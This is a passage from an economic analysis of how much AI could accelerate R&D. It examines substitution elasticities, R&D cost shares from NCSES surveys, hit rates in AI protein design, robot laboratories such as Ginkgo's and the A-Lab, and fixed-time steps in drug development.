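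US nuclear weapons laboratories had to replace the experiment they had relied on since 1945 when the country stopped explosive testing after September 1992, having carried out more than a thousand tests. Over the next decade and more, they built much faster supercomputers and wrote programs that simulate an explosion in three dimensions. The whole effort cost billions of dollars a year. Simulation and smaller experiments replaced full tests for keeping existing warheads in service.

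The laboratories still had to measure a great deal. They take X-ray images of mock warheads as conventional explosives compress them. In tunnels under Nevada they shock small amounts of plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and at the National Ignition Facility in California they use 192 lasers to create conditions close to those in an exploding weapon. No program could predict how plutonium changes over decades, so scientists mixed in an isotope that decays faster, which made the metal age more than ten times as fast as normal. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the evidence in 2006 and concluded that the plutonium cores of most warhead types would last at least a century.

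This looks like a case where σ was near 0 at first and much higher after 15 years, but two circumstances made the substitution easier. The simulations rest on records of the old tests, so the laboratories partly replaced new measurements with earlier ones, which a young field would not have. The laboratories also narrowed their goal to vouching for tested designs as they age, which is easier than vouching for radically new ones.

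Aircraft design shows a milder version of the same change. Boeing engineers report that they physically tested about 77 wing designs for the 767, around 1980, and about 11 for the 787 a quarter of a century later, because by then they did most of the comparison between designs on computers. Other steps then determined how long the whole project took. Boeing still bent a full-size 787 wing on a test rig and flew test aircraft for well over a year. The 787 took more than seven years from launch to first delivery, compared with four for the 767, largely because of trouble with suppliers and assembly.

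AI might shorten the search for new methods, since inventing a method is largely cognitive labor, though researchers would still need experiments to check whether a new method can reliably replace an old one. An estimate based on today's laboratories may therefore understate how far AI can replace slow steps over a decade or two, at least until only the irreplaceable tests are left.

### Choosing projects with few slow steps

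A project cannot skip a necessary step, but a funder or scientist can choose between projects, and the best choice changes when AI makes some of them cheap. Suppose a funder divides its budget equally between computational and experimental projects, and AI makes the computational ones 20 times as productive and the experimental ones 1.5 times as productive. If the two kinds of results are interchangeable, the funder can move all its money to computational projects and get 20 times as much. If it needs both kinds in fixed proportions, it can get only about 2.8 times as much.

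The goal determines which case applies. An engineer who wants to cut a factory's energy use may do as well with better control software as with a new material, but a patient with heart disease gains nothing from faster progress in number theory. Even medical projects cannot always replace each other. Jones gives the example of longevity. People depend on many organs, so living much longer would require overcoming cancer, heart disease, dementia and several other conditions. Moving effort to the easy projects also runs into diminishing returns, because it uses up the best of them sooner.

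Choosing better projects can help even when each one needs a fixed amount of slow work. Jones compares research to walking down a corridor of closed doors, most of which lead to broom closets. AI can label some of the doors. GNoME, a Google DeepMind program for finding new materials, suggested about ten times as many stable materials as were already known. If such suggestions raise the success rate from one project in ten to one in five, each success takes half as many experiments and approvals and half as much analysis. The number of successes doubles without any substitution inside a project. This works only if AI is good at predicting success, and a long list of candidates can instead add work by creating more to test.

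### Criticisms of weak-link reasoning

Two critics have challenged Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's weak-link model of the whole economy, which uses a σ of 0.2 between tasks in producing goods and services. Several of the critics' points also apply to research.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey objects that new ideas in the model raise productivity across all tasks, while real companies have strong reasons to focus on the bottleneck. Baumol's cost disease strengthens this objection, because a slow step takes up a growing share of the budget, which increases the reward for speeding it up. Defenders of the model can answer that this reward has existed for decades, yet education and construction, in Benjamin Jones's account, still have not improved the way farming has. That is good evidence that some tasks were hard to improve with past tools. It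 is weaker evidence about AI, and Jones thinks a cognitive technology may suit services better than earlier machines did.

Coey also proposes adding "digital workers" to the model as a third input alongside capital and labor. But in the model, capital can already fully replace people at any task where it is productive enough, so digital workers would matter only if they could do tasks that other machines cannot. The disagreement is then about how fast automation spreads, and σ stays the same.

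Coey's point about joint work is more fundamental. The model assigns each task to either a person or a machine, but people often use AI as an aid, which may make them faster at the tasks that machines cannot do alone. Benjamin Jones's research model also leaves this out, since human productivity in it never changes. If AI made people 50% more productive at all their remaining tasks, the ceiling of 2.25 from the standard example would rise to about 3.4. AI assistance would help most with slow steps that consist of human effort, such as repairing an instrument, and would do little for steps that consist of waiting.

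Finally, Coey doubts that parameters from past decades will still hold once AI changes research. For example, better retrieval and recombination of earlier work could raise φ, and better direction of research could raise λ. The same doubt applies to σ, since neither the team study nor the study of research capital has data later than 2019. Neither the defenders nor the critics have offered newer estimates. Coey quotes the economists' saying that it takes a model to beat a model, and grants that proposing extensions is much easier than building them.

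The blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Charles Jones speak at a conference, argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. The blogger thinks AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when learning began to transfer from one task to another, and that the economic data Jones and Tonetti use end too early to show the effect. The blogger expects AI to be more productive than humans by about 2030 at every task that growth requires, including physical ones. The evidence is mainly measurements by the evaluation organization METR, which show AI systems completing steadily longer tasks, and recent work on robot dexterity. METR's measurements mostly concern software, so the extension to physical work is the part most open to question.

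The claim about σ is partly right. In the formulas used here, doubling every input doubles output whatever σ is, so complementarity does not limit growth as long as all the inputs can grow together. If robots can do every human task and factories can build more robots, human labor is no longer a bottleneck. But σ still determines how much any other scarce input limits output, and Bayesian Investor expects such limits to remain, giving energy as an example. In research, some of the slow steps, such as waiting for cells to grow, were never human labor.

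## What R&D money is spent on

The ceiling on a speed-up depends on σ and on s, the cost share of the tasks that AI makes cheap. Companies record what they spend, so s should be easier to find than σ, but their accounts don't separate cognitive labor, which is mostly what AI takes over, from other labor. They group the biologist who designs an experiment with the technician who feeds the mice. Jones uses one third for s, which counts everything other than labor as machines.

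### US business R&D in 2023

Companies performed $722 billion of research and development (R&D) in the United States in 2023, according to an annual survey by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics and the US Census Bureau (*Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*). Development made up 79% of this and basic research only 6%, so most of the money went into turning existing knowledge into products.

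The table below combines the cost of R&D that companies paid for themselves with the cost of R&D they performed but others paid for. NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference* covers the first set, which makes up most of the total. NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by others and performed by the company* covers the other $86 billion, which customers and governments paid for.

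| Type of cost, 2023 | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries, wages and benefits | 388 | 53.7% |
| Stock awards to staff | 85 | 11.7% |
| Temporary staff | 31 | 4.2% |
| Materials and supplies | 46 | 6.3% |
| Depreciation of buildings, equipment and other assets | 27 | 3.7% |
| Rent for buildings and equipment | 12 | 1.7% |
| Equipment charged in the year of purchase | 12 | 1.6% |
| Purchased services other than R&D | 25 | 3.5% |
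| Royalties and licenses | 4 | 0.6% |
| All other costs | 93 | 12.9% |

The first three lines add up to 70%, close to Jones's two thirds. Of the other 30%, equipment and buildings (depreciation, rent and equipment expensed immediately) account for only 7 percentage points, about as much as materials. The largest part of that 30% is a remainder that the survey does not break down. If only equipment and buildings became infinitely productive, the ceiling at σ = 1/2 would be 1.16, compared with 2.25 when s is one third.

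The $86 billion of work for outside customers is spent differently, with 61% going to pay of all kinds (56% to salaries and benefits alone) and 10% to materials. Aerospace companies and firms that sell research services do more than half of this work, so its breakdown is a poor guide to the rest of R&D spending.

### Software, chips, aircraft and drugs

NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* gives the same cost categories for individual industries in 2022. In the table, pay includes stock awards and temporary staff, and other costs include royalties.

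| Share of R&D spending, 2022 | Software publishers | Semiconductors and other electronic components | Aerospace | Pharmaceuticals | All industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 80% | 64% | 61% | 54% | 68% |
| Equipment and buildings | 3% | 7% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Materials | 2% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| Purchased services | 4% | 0.4% | 3% | 8% | 3% |
| Other costs | 10% | 20% | 25% | 22% | 15% |

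As expected, software spends the largest share of its R&D budget on pay and pharmaceuticals the smallest. But the three physical industries still spend a surprisingly large share on people. Pay is more than half of the budget even in pharmaceuticals, and materials are no more than a tenth anywhere in the table.

Some of the remaining differences probably come from bookkeeping. Aerospace companies are unlikely to need less equipment than software publishers, given their test rigs and prototypes. They report a quarter of their R&D spending under other costs, and NCSES lists large defense contractors' R&D reporting as a known source of error in the survey.

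### What the accounts leave out

The pay line covers everyone who directly supports R&D, including managers and clerks. Of the 2.1 million people on companies' R&D staff in 2023, NCSES classed 68% as researchers (including their managers), 24% as technicians, and 9% as other support staff.

These job titles do not separate thinking from hands-on work. In 2022, technicians made up 14% of R&D staff at software publishers and 15% at drug companies, according to NCSES's *Domestic total employment, R&D employment, and level of education of researchers*. A technician at a software company may work at a keyboard all day, and a researcher at a drug company may spend the day at the bench.

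Purchased services include labor too. When a company pays an outside firm to maintain a database or repair a microscope, it records the whole payment as a service, including the part that covers the firm's wages. Computing has no separate line, so spending on rented computing power could fall under rent, purchased services or other costs.

Both tables cover only R&D that companies did themselves, so they leave out experiments that a company buys from someone else. Companies spent another $45 billion in 2023 on domestic R&D that others carried out for them. Clinical trials are a large part of this trade. NCSES estimates that US companies did about $31 billion of trial work worldwide for outside customers, though more than half of that estimate comes from statistical adjustments for missing answers. The pharmaceutical column therefore understates the share of a new drug's cost that goes to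 testing it in people.

When a company builds a laboratory or buys large equipment, it records the purchase as an asset, and only the yearly depreciation counts as R&D expense. In 2023 companies bought $38 billion of long-lived assets for R&D and recorded $27 billion of depreciation. The OECD's *Research and Development Statistics* instead lists capital spending on land, buildings and instruments separately from labor and other running costs. On that basis, pay would be 69% of the US total, one percentage point less than in the first table, and capital spending would be 5%. The choice of method makes more difference in drug research, where companies spent $8.2 billion on R&D assets in 2023, about twice the depreciation they had recorded the year before.

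Some equipment doesn't appear in its users' budgets, so a research group may depend completely on a machine and still show almost no spending on equipment. One example is the Diamond Light Source, a British synchrotron (a ring-shaped particle accelerator whose X-rays reveal the structure of materials and proteins). *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) cites a study which found that, after the synchrotron opened, scientists based nearby published more than British scientists elsewhere.

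The accounts also measure money and not time, so a long wait for trial results may hardly show up in them.

### Splitting the pay line

Since no survey separates cognitive from hands-on work, the split has to rest partly on assumptions. The one below is an illustration for software publishers and drug companies. The headcounts and the share of spending that goes on pay are NCSES's figures for 2022. The rest are guesses:

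- A technician or support worker costs half as much as a researcher.
- At software publishers, cognitive work takes up 95% of researchers' time and 80% of everyone else's.
- At drug companies, it takes up 60% of researchers' time, 10% of technicians' and 70% of support staff's.

Researchers then account for 80% of the pay at drug companies, technicians for 9% and support staff for 11%. If each group's pay is weighted by the share of its time spent on cognitive work, 57% of the pay goes to cognitive labor. Pay is 54% of R&D spending, so cognitive labor accounts for 31% of that spending. The same calculation gives 75% for software publishers.

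The lower half of the table applies the ceiling formula, (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)), to these shares, assuming that AI does all the cognitive labor at no cost.

| Illustrative split | Software publishers | Pharmaceuticals |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive labor | 75% | 31% |
| Hands-on labor | 5% | 24% |
| Everything else | 20% | 46% |
| Ceiling at σ = 1/4 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Ceiling at σ = 1/2 | 16 | 2.1 |
| Ceiling at σ = 3/4 | 250 | 4.3 |
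| Ceiling at σ = 1/2 if the freed money cannot move | 4.0 | 1.4 |

At σ = 1/2, free cognitive labor could speed up software R&D by more than the factor of ten that Jones calls transformative, but it would only about double the pace of drug research. Even if robots also did all the hands-on work for free, eliminating all spending on pay, drug research could speed up at most 4.8-fold, because the rest of the budget, from reagents to outside services, would still cost what it does now.

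The software ceiling is much more sensitive than the drug ceiling to the guessed share of researchers' time spent on cognitive work. At σ = 1/2, the drug ceiling is 1.6 if drug researchers spend 40% of their time on cognitive work and 2.7 if they spend 80%. The software ceiling falls to about 10 if cognitive work takes up 85% of software researchers' time, and rises to about 22 if it takes up all of it. The ceiling depends on the remaining share, 1 − s, and when that share is small, a small error in s causes a large error in the ceiling.

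The accounts describe the leftover costs worst. If half of purchased services and other costs is really cognitive labor, the ceiling nearly doubles for software, to about 30, and rises to 3.3 for drugs. If bought-in trials added a fifth to drug companies' spending and contained no cognitive labor, however, the original drug ceiling of 2.1 would fall to 1.8. None of these corrections brings drug research near a tenfold speed-up at σ = 1/2. The ceiling for software depends on costs that nobody has itemized.

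### How deep learning changes the mix

All these shares reflect how companies organized research in 2022 and 2023. A laboratory that adopts a new method may divide its money quite differently. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson examined this for deep learning, the method behind nearly all recent AI, which trains large neural networks on data.

US universities spend about 4% of their direct R&D money on capital equipment and software, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. The share is about 6% in science and engineering as a whole and 15% in physics and materials science. To estimate how much performance in deep learning depends on computing and how much on people, they collected the computing cost and performance of 151 models for two computer vision tasks, published between 2012 and 2021. They also used a neural network to estimate each team's skill from its members' publication records.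 They conclude that a firm doing deep learning research in a competitive market would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as US science and engineering are now.

They then ask what would happen to growth if all research became like this. Their idea production function, with symbols converted, is

dA/dt = B · K^β · L^γ · A^φ,

where K is research capital, L is research labor and B sets the scale. In the long run, ideas grow at the rate

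g = n · (β + γ) / (1 − β − φ),

where n is the growth rate of the population. The exponent β appears twice because capital, unlike the number of people, responds to growth. Better technology makes the economy richer, a richer economy invests in more computers, and more computers produce more ideas. The economists estimate that productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its average over the past 70 years.

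The size of that effect depends on how γ, the exponent on labor, changes. With the economists' illustrative values of 1/2 for φ and 2/5 for γ, raising capital's share of costs from 6% to 30% makes long-run growth 1.9 times as fast. But holding γ fixed assumes that computing adds to researchers' contribution without reducing it. If γ fell by as much as β rose, the same change in shares would make growth only 1.27 times as fast.

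The formula also sets σ between capital and labor at 1, so enough computers could make up for any shortage of researchers. Growiec and colleagues' preferred estimates are below 1, which would rule that out, but Besiroglu and colleagues report that their results hold under other values of σ. It is harder to know whether two computer vision tasks can represent research in general. Image recognition improves fairly predictably as models get bigger, and scoring the results requires no lab work such as growing cell cultures. A chemistry laboratory that adopts deep learning still buys reagents, so the high capital share would apply only to the part of its work that runs on computers.

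Even so, the study shows that machines can take up a growing share of a budget even as they improve. Besiroglu and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that the computing used for milestone AI models had been doubling about every six months since deep learning arrived. The price of computing fell far more slowly, so the cost of training a leading model rose steeply. Leading AI companies now spend more on computing than on researchers' pay.

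### How spending moves to the steps that remain

Baumol's cost disease predicts the opposite, that whatever becomes cheap takes a smaller share of spending. The machines' share rises when they take over a new task, because the money for it moves from pay to equipment, but falls when they improve at tasks they already do and σ is below 1. Aghion and colleagues use these opposing effects to explain how capital's share of national income could stay roughly constant through a century of automation.

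A laboratory could go through both changes in turn. Machines might start with a third of its budget and then take over half of the human tasks, at first for the same cost as people, which would double their share to two thirds. If they then became 100 times as productive at all their tasks, with σ = 1/2, their share would fall to 17%, half of what it was at the start, even though they would be doing more of the work. Someone who saw only the final accounts might think that machines had become less important.

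Today's shares can mislead in the same way about which steps matter. If tasks with a cost share s become m times cheaper, their new share is

s · m^(−(1−σ)) / [ (1 − s) + s · m^(−(1−σ)) ].

Take a step that now costs 5% of the budget, such as keeping laboratory animals, and suppose that everything else becomes cheaper while this step does not. With σ at 1/2, the budget changes like this:

| Cost of everything else | Share of the budget that goes on the slow step | Speed-up of research |
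|---|---|---|
| As now | 5% | 1 |
| 10 times cheaper | 14% | 8 |
| 100 times cheaper | 34% | 48 |
| 1,000 times cheaper | 62% | 156 |
| Free | 100% | 400 |

The slow step takes half of the budget once everything else is 361 times cheaper. If the laboratory needs its inputs in fixed proportions (σ = 0), a 19-fold fall in the cost of everything else is enough, and the speed-up can never exceed 20-fold. The laboratory keeps many more animals than before because the experiments it can now design and analyze for almost nothing all need them, so the extra spending is not wasted.

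Improving animal care becomes more valuable as its share of the budget grows. Making it 1% more efficient speeds up research by 0.05% at the start and by 0.62% after the thousandfold fall. A research manager today would reasonably buy better software instead, but should want to work on animal care well before it dominates the budget, since new ways of keeping or replacing animals may take years to develop.

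Economists have seen this pattern between industries. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, cited in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, found in historical US data that uneven innovation across sectors slowed overall productivity growth. There is less evidence of the pattern within research, although Bronwyn Hall's example of particle physics is consistent with it.

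In the business survey, the shares of spending have changed little so far. According to NCSES, pay made up 67% of R&D spending in 2018 and 70% in 2023. Under Baumol's argument, pay's share should rise if equipment is getting cheaper, but most of this rise came from stock awards, which nearly tripled. Without them, pay went from 64.6% to 65.6% of the remaining costs, while equipment and buildings stayed at about 7%. Some companies also tightened their definition of R&D in 2023, which makes such small differences hard to interpret.

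Those figures end at a time when AI systems could do far less research than they can now, so they are weak evidence of how far the shift will go. As a rough indication, the illustrative split implies that if cognitive labor were free and no other cost changed, hands-on labor would rise from 24% to 34% of drug companies' own R&D spending, and materials from 9% to 14%. Most of the rest would go to outside services, equipment and costs the survey doesn't explain.

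## Physical experiments and robot laboratories

At σ = 1/2, free cognitive labor would only about double the pace of drug research, because somebody still has to mix, dose and measure. How much physical work holds a laboratory back depends on how many tests it can run and how many of them succeed:

successes per year = tests per year × hit rate.

AI can increase the share of tests that succeed by choosing better candidates, and the number of tests by doing the lab work. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* examines chips, robotics and biomedicine, and names experimental throughput as the most likely limit on automated research in general.

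Instruments, money and manual labor all limit how many tests a laboratory can run. If a technician has 30 hours a week at the bench and each test takes 20 minutes of handling, they can run 90 tests a week. Equipment that cuts the handling to two minutes raises that to 900, if the instruments can keep up. But at $50 of materials per test, the weekly bill rises from $4,500 to $45,000, so the budget may limit testing well before the technician's time does.

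### Ranking candidates before testing them

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model the first route as a prioritized search. A company looking for a drug has a huge list of possible molecules, and a predictive model gives each one a probability of success, q. A test costs c, measured as a fraction of what one success is worth. The best plan is to start with the most promising molecule, work down the list and stop at the first success. The company gives up when q falls below c, because the next test would cost more than its expected return.

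If n molecules are worth testing, the chance that the search succeeds is

F = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ).

The expected number of tests, D, is the sum of the chances of reaching each one: 1 for the first, 1 − q₁ for the second, and so on. The expected profit is F − cD.

In *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues use a simpler version in which every test has the same hit rate, γ, and a success takes 1/γ tests on average. A hypothetical laboratory with a hit rate of 1% needs 100 tests per success. If AI raises the rate to 10%, the laboratory needs 10 tests per success, so the same staff and equipment produce ten times as many successes.

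A hit rate cannot exceed 100%, so a laboratory that already succeeds with one test in ten can gain at most another factor of ten from raising it. Agrawal and colleagues calculate scientific productivity by multiplying the hit rate by the number of tests per scientist and by the team's productivity at finding questions and ideas. This assumes that σ is 1 between the stages, which is realistic for the hit rate only until nearly every test succeeds.

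Better predictions can also increase the amount of lab testing. If a success is worth $100,000 and a test costs $2,000, any candidate with at least a 2% chance of success is worth testing, so predictions that identify more such candidates lead to more tests.

| What the predictions show | Candidates worth testing | Expected number of tests | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI: ten candidates at 3%, the rest at 1% | 10 | 8.8 | 26% |
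| With AI: five candidates at 15%, the rest below 2% | 5 | 3.7 | 56% |
| With AI: 100 candidates at 4%, the rest below 2% | 100 | 24.6 | 98% |

Both improvements raise expected profit from about $9,000 to nearly $50,000, but one cuts expected testing by more than half, while the other nearly triples it. *Superhuman science*, an earlier paper by the same economists, also found that AI can increase or decrease the demand for testing. If demand rises, a laboratory with no spare capacity gets only part of the benefit.

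Under the search plan, the company must wait for each result before starting the next test. With a hit rate of 10%, testing up to 22 candidates gives a 90% chance of at least one success. Testing them one at a time and stopping at the first success takes nine tests on average, while testing them all at once always takes 22. If each test takes a day, working in sequence saves an average of 13 tests but adds about eight days. If each test takes six months, the sequence lasts four and a half years on average, and most companies would rather pay for the extra tests.

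Agrawal and colleagues therefore expect two kinds of laboratory, one that runs slow tests in parallel and one that runs fast tests in sequence. Faster tests help the sequential laboratory more, because it saves time on every round. It can also use each result to improve the next prediction. But switching to fast sequential testing requires a laboratory to change its equipment and its way of working at the same time, so it may stay with slow parallel testing even when switching would be better.

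### Hit rates in protein design

Hit rates have risen considerably in protein design. OpenAI estimates that the proteins it redesigned with the start-up Retro Biosciences have around 10^1000 possible variants, while a typical laboratory screen covers a few thousand. A screen's success therefore depends almost entirely on which variants the laboratory chooses to test.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described a test of whether a general-purpose model could do this work. Researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where a new protein should attach. The model wrote code that designed the shapes of small proteins to fit there. A specialized program then supplied the amino acid sequences, and other specialized models helped select the candidates. The company Onava made and tested 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%)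 bound their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a program built for protein design, reported 19%, though on a partly different set of targets.

The hit rate varied widely between targets. The 35 hits consisted of 18 for IL-17A, a protein involved in inflammation, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells. If each target had an equal share of the designs, the hit rates ranged from 28% down to less than 2%. At those rates, a team that needed one binder for each target would expect to run about 110 tests, more than half of them for TrkA, compared with 46 if all five targets had the average hit rate. One hit is too few to estimate TrkA's rate reliably, but a project that needs binders for all of its targets can't use the average to plan how many tests to run.

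GPT-6.2 did better when it wrote new sequences for binders that already existed. For the target MDM2, 75 of 88 redesigned proteins bound, but for PD-1 only 8 of 59 did. When it redesigned the binding loops of small antibodies, 128 of 182 worked.

AI agents can also run the whole design process. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave Anthropic's model a single prompt containing the working knowledge needed for a design campaign, but not which part of a target to aim for or which sequences to use. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026), the campaign produced binders for 14 of 15 targets. Using an agent mainly saves cognitive labor, since experts normally spend days working with the software on such a campaign.

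It may save much less bench work. Shanehsazzadeh notes that current methods already find binders for many targets with only tens of designs. Cutting 30 tests to 3 saves little if a project spends most of its money on later steps. Binding is also only the first of many properties a drug needs. The OpenAI experiment did not show whether the new proteins bind only to their targets, stay stable, have the intended effect on cells or are safe in people.

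### What AlphaFold changed in drug discovery

AlphaFold has had longer to affect drug research. Google DeepMind has published more than 200 million of its predicted protein structures, and researchers use them to choose targets, plan experiments and interpret unclear measurements.

A structure makes testing more productive only if it helps chemists choose better molecules. In 2022, Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues used AlphaFold structures of bacterial proteins to predict which antibacterial compounds would bind to which proteins. Their predictions were no better than chance, but experimentally measured structures worked about as badly, so the weak step was predicting how molecules bind. In 2024, Jiankun Lyu, Brian Shoichet and colleagues had more success when they screened huge libraries of molecules on a computer against two receptors. In lab tests, the molecules they picked with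 AlphaFold structures had about the same hit rate as those they picked with measured ones. The two studies suggest that AlphaFold can often replace a measured structure, but that other factors were already determining whether chemists got hits.

AlphaFold changed the later steps much less. About nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials fail, mostly because they don't work well enough or are toxic. A company can learn little from a protein's shape about whether blocking the protein will help a patient. Agrawal and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that designing a drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average and might one day take months or even weeks. Faster design would not shorten the testing, though.

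Good predictions also depend on earlier experiments. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. Agrawal and colleagues mention an AI model that found a candidate antibiotic against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that resists many drugs. To train the model, researchers tested about 7,500 compounds on the bacterium. Researchers in fields that lack such data have to produce it, which is one reason to automate laboratory work.

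### A closed-loop laboratory

In a closed-loop laboratory, an AI system chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the results determine what the system tries next. *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes one that OpenAI set up with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of molecules taken from cells, rather than in living cells. The mixture's many ingredients affect one another, so it is hard to find the cheapest good recipe without testing many recipes.

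GPT-5 started each round by choosing recipes and specifying which liquids should go into each of the hundreds of tiny wells on a plastic plate. Software checked that the robots could carry out the plan. The robots then filled the plates, kept them at the right temperature and measured how brightly each well glowed. The test protein, sfGFP, is fluorescent, so a brighter well contains more of it. GPT-5 analyzed the measurements and designed the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 recipes, the cost of making the protein had fallen by 40%.

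The laboratory combined the search model's two kinds of testing. It ran thousands of tests in parallel in each round and used the results to guide the next round. The result could also make other experiments cheaper, since many laboratories use cell-free synthesis to make proteins for testing.

People still had to prepare the reagents, load the machines and watch over the system. Machine Herald (2026), a news site with articles written by AI, reports that measurements of the same mixture at first varied by more than 40%. Laboratory staff adjusted the reagent concentrations by hand and brought the typical variation down to 17%. The number of repeats needed to detect a given difference grows with the square of the variation, so without this fix the laboratory would have needed about five and a half times as many reactions to detect the same difference. People also had to catch design errors,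 such as mistakes in converting units, in two of the 480 plates.

It is less clear how well the approach works for proteins that don't glow. When the team tried 12 other proteins, only six showed up in a standard laboratory test, according to Machine Herald. Fluorescent proteins are unusually convenient to test because a machine can measure them in seconds without further preparation.

AI can also improve bench work without robots. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had made a standard cloning procedure 79 times as efficient over several rounds of experiments with the start-up Red Queen Bio. This kind of cloning inserts a piece of DNA into cells, which then copy it. Scientists did the bench work and gave the model the results. The gain matters most to researchers who need very large collections of DNA variants. A laboratory that needs only a few copies of one gene probably had enough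 already, so the gain would hardly speed up its projects.

### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab, an earlier robot laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, showed that fast experiments can also produce mistakes quickly. It makes inorganic powders. Its robots weigh and mix the ingredients, heat them in a furnace, grind the product and measure how it scatters X-rays. AI models suggest recipes based on published ones, interpret the X-ray pattern and propose a new recipe if the first one fails. In November 2023, the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, and described them as new.

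A few months later, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reexamined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. Many of the automated X-ray analyses fitted the measurements poorly. They argued that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. In the predicted compounds, different metal atoms sit in an orderly pattern, but in the known compounds the same atoms are mixed at random over the same positions. The two structures can produce very similar X-ray patterns.

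Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, acknowledged that a person could analyze the patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. That defense is reasonable for the robots, which mixed and heated powders for 17 days with little help, but the headline result depended on the analysis. Because this weak step was cognitive, better AI may fix it more easily than it could fix a physical fault such as a broken furnace.

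### What robots leave to people

Robots work best with liquids in standard containers. Powders clump and stick to surfaces, tissue samples differ from one another, and animals move. Someone often has to prepare the material before a machine can handle it, and this may take longer than the measurement. If preparation takes 5 of the 20 minutes a technician spends on each test, automating everything else makes the technician at most four times as productive.

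Breakdowns are a further problem, because small failure rates add up over a long run. A robot that completes 99.9% of its movements without a fault would have a 61% chance of getting through a run of 500 movements without one, but less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000. A laboratory can design its robots to recover from common faults, such as a dropped tube, but it still needs somebody to replace worn parts and clear up spills. One technician can look after many machines, so repairs limit throughput less than preparing every sample by hand does.

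Unusual procedures are often not worth automating. If it takes 120 hours to program a robot and check that it performs a procedure correctly, and the robot then saves 18 minutes per test, the laboratory recovers that time after 400 tests. Much exploratory research never repeats a procedure that often. AI can reduce the number of tests needed by writing the program quickly, but people still have to run trial batches and compare the results with those obtained by hand.

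More capable robots could remove many of these limits. Agrawal and colleagues point out that progress in robotics may depend at least as much on software as on hardware. If so, better AI would also speed up testing by improving the robots. A robot that could use ordinary laboratory equipment would help most, since it would not need a special machine for each procedure. The results from Ginkgo and the A-Lab don't show how close such robots are to being developed, because both laboratories arranged their equipment around a narrow set of tasks.

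### Measurements that miss what matters

The prioritized-search model assumes that a positive test is conclusive, but in drug research a positive laboratory result often means only that a compound is worth testing further.

Suppose that one compound in 1,000 would help patients, and that a cheap bench test passes 90% of the useful compounds but also 5% of the useless ones. Out of 100,000 compounds, 90 useful and 4,995 useless ones pass, so fewer than 2% of those that pass are useful. If robots test ten times as many compounds, ten times as many pass, but the useful share stays the same. A company that can afford to take 100 compounds to the next stage still gets about two useful ones. If the test passed only 0.5% of the useless compounds, the company would get about 15.

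Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of R&D spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, even though companies had learned to make and screen compounds far more cheaply. Stricter regulation and competition from good older drugs explain part of the decline. In 2016, Scannell and Jim Bosley suggested that poor laboratory models of disease were another cause. They calculated that raising the correlation between a laboratory test and the outcome in patients by 0.1 could help as much as screening ten or 100 times as many compounds.

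AI might help find tests that better predict how a drug will affect patients, for example by combining many measurements of a cell. But researchers can validate a test only by comparing its predictions with what happened to patients, and for many diseases they have few successful drugs to use in that comparison.

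## Research steps that take a fixed amount of calendar time

Hiring more people barely shortens the time it takes to check a laboratory test against what happens to patients, because diseases progress at their own speed. Many fields depend on processes like this. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day. Mice need about three months per generation, so combining several altered genes through four rounds of breeding takes a year. Engineers usually test concrete 28 days after pouring it. Astronomers who look for planets by the slight dimming of a star want to see a planet pass in front of the star at least three times, which takes two years or more if its orbit is like Earth's.

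Researchers can sometimes speed up the process they are studying. Drug companies store a new drug at 40°C for six months to estimate how long it will keep at room temperature. Regulators still ask for about a year of data from normal storage, because heat can set off reactions that would not happen on a pharmacy shelf.

Large instruments and factories also take years to build. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva started up 14 years after its member states approved it, and Inference Magazine estimates that construction of a leading-edge chip factory takes three to five years. These times depend mostly on money, permits and the supply of specialized parts, not on laws of nature, so a richer or better organized project can shorten them. The same is true of the months researchers spend recruiting volunteers or waiting for a grant.

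### A drug program with instant design

Some of the time drug development takes is fixed, and some could be shortened with more money. A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 measures its benefit in a larger group. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder, 2016) lists average durations from a 2010 study by Steven Paul and colleagues. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives longer trial times for 2011 to 2020. The table shows, for each set of figures, how much time a company would save if AI could instantly complete discovery, the stage in which chemists find and design the molecule.

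| Stage | Years, 2010 study | Years, with 2011–2020 trial times |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 | 4.5 |
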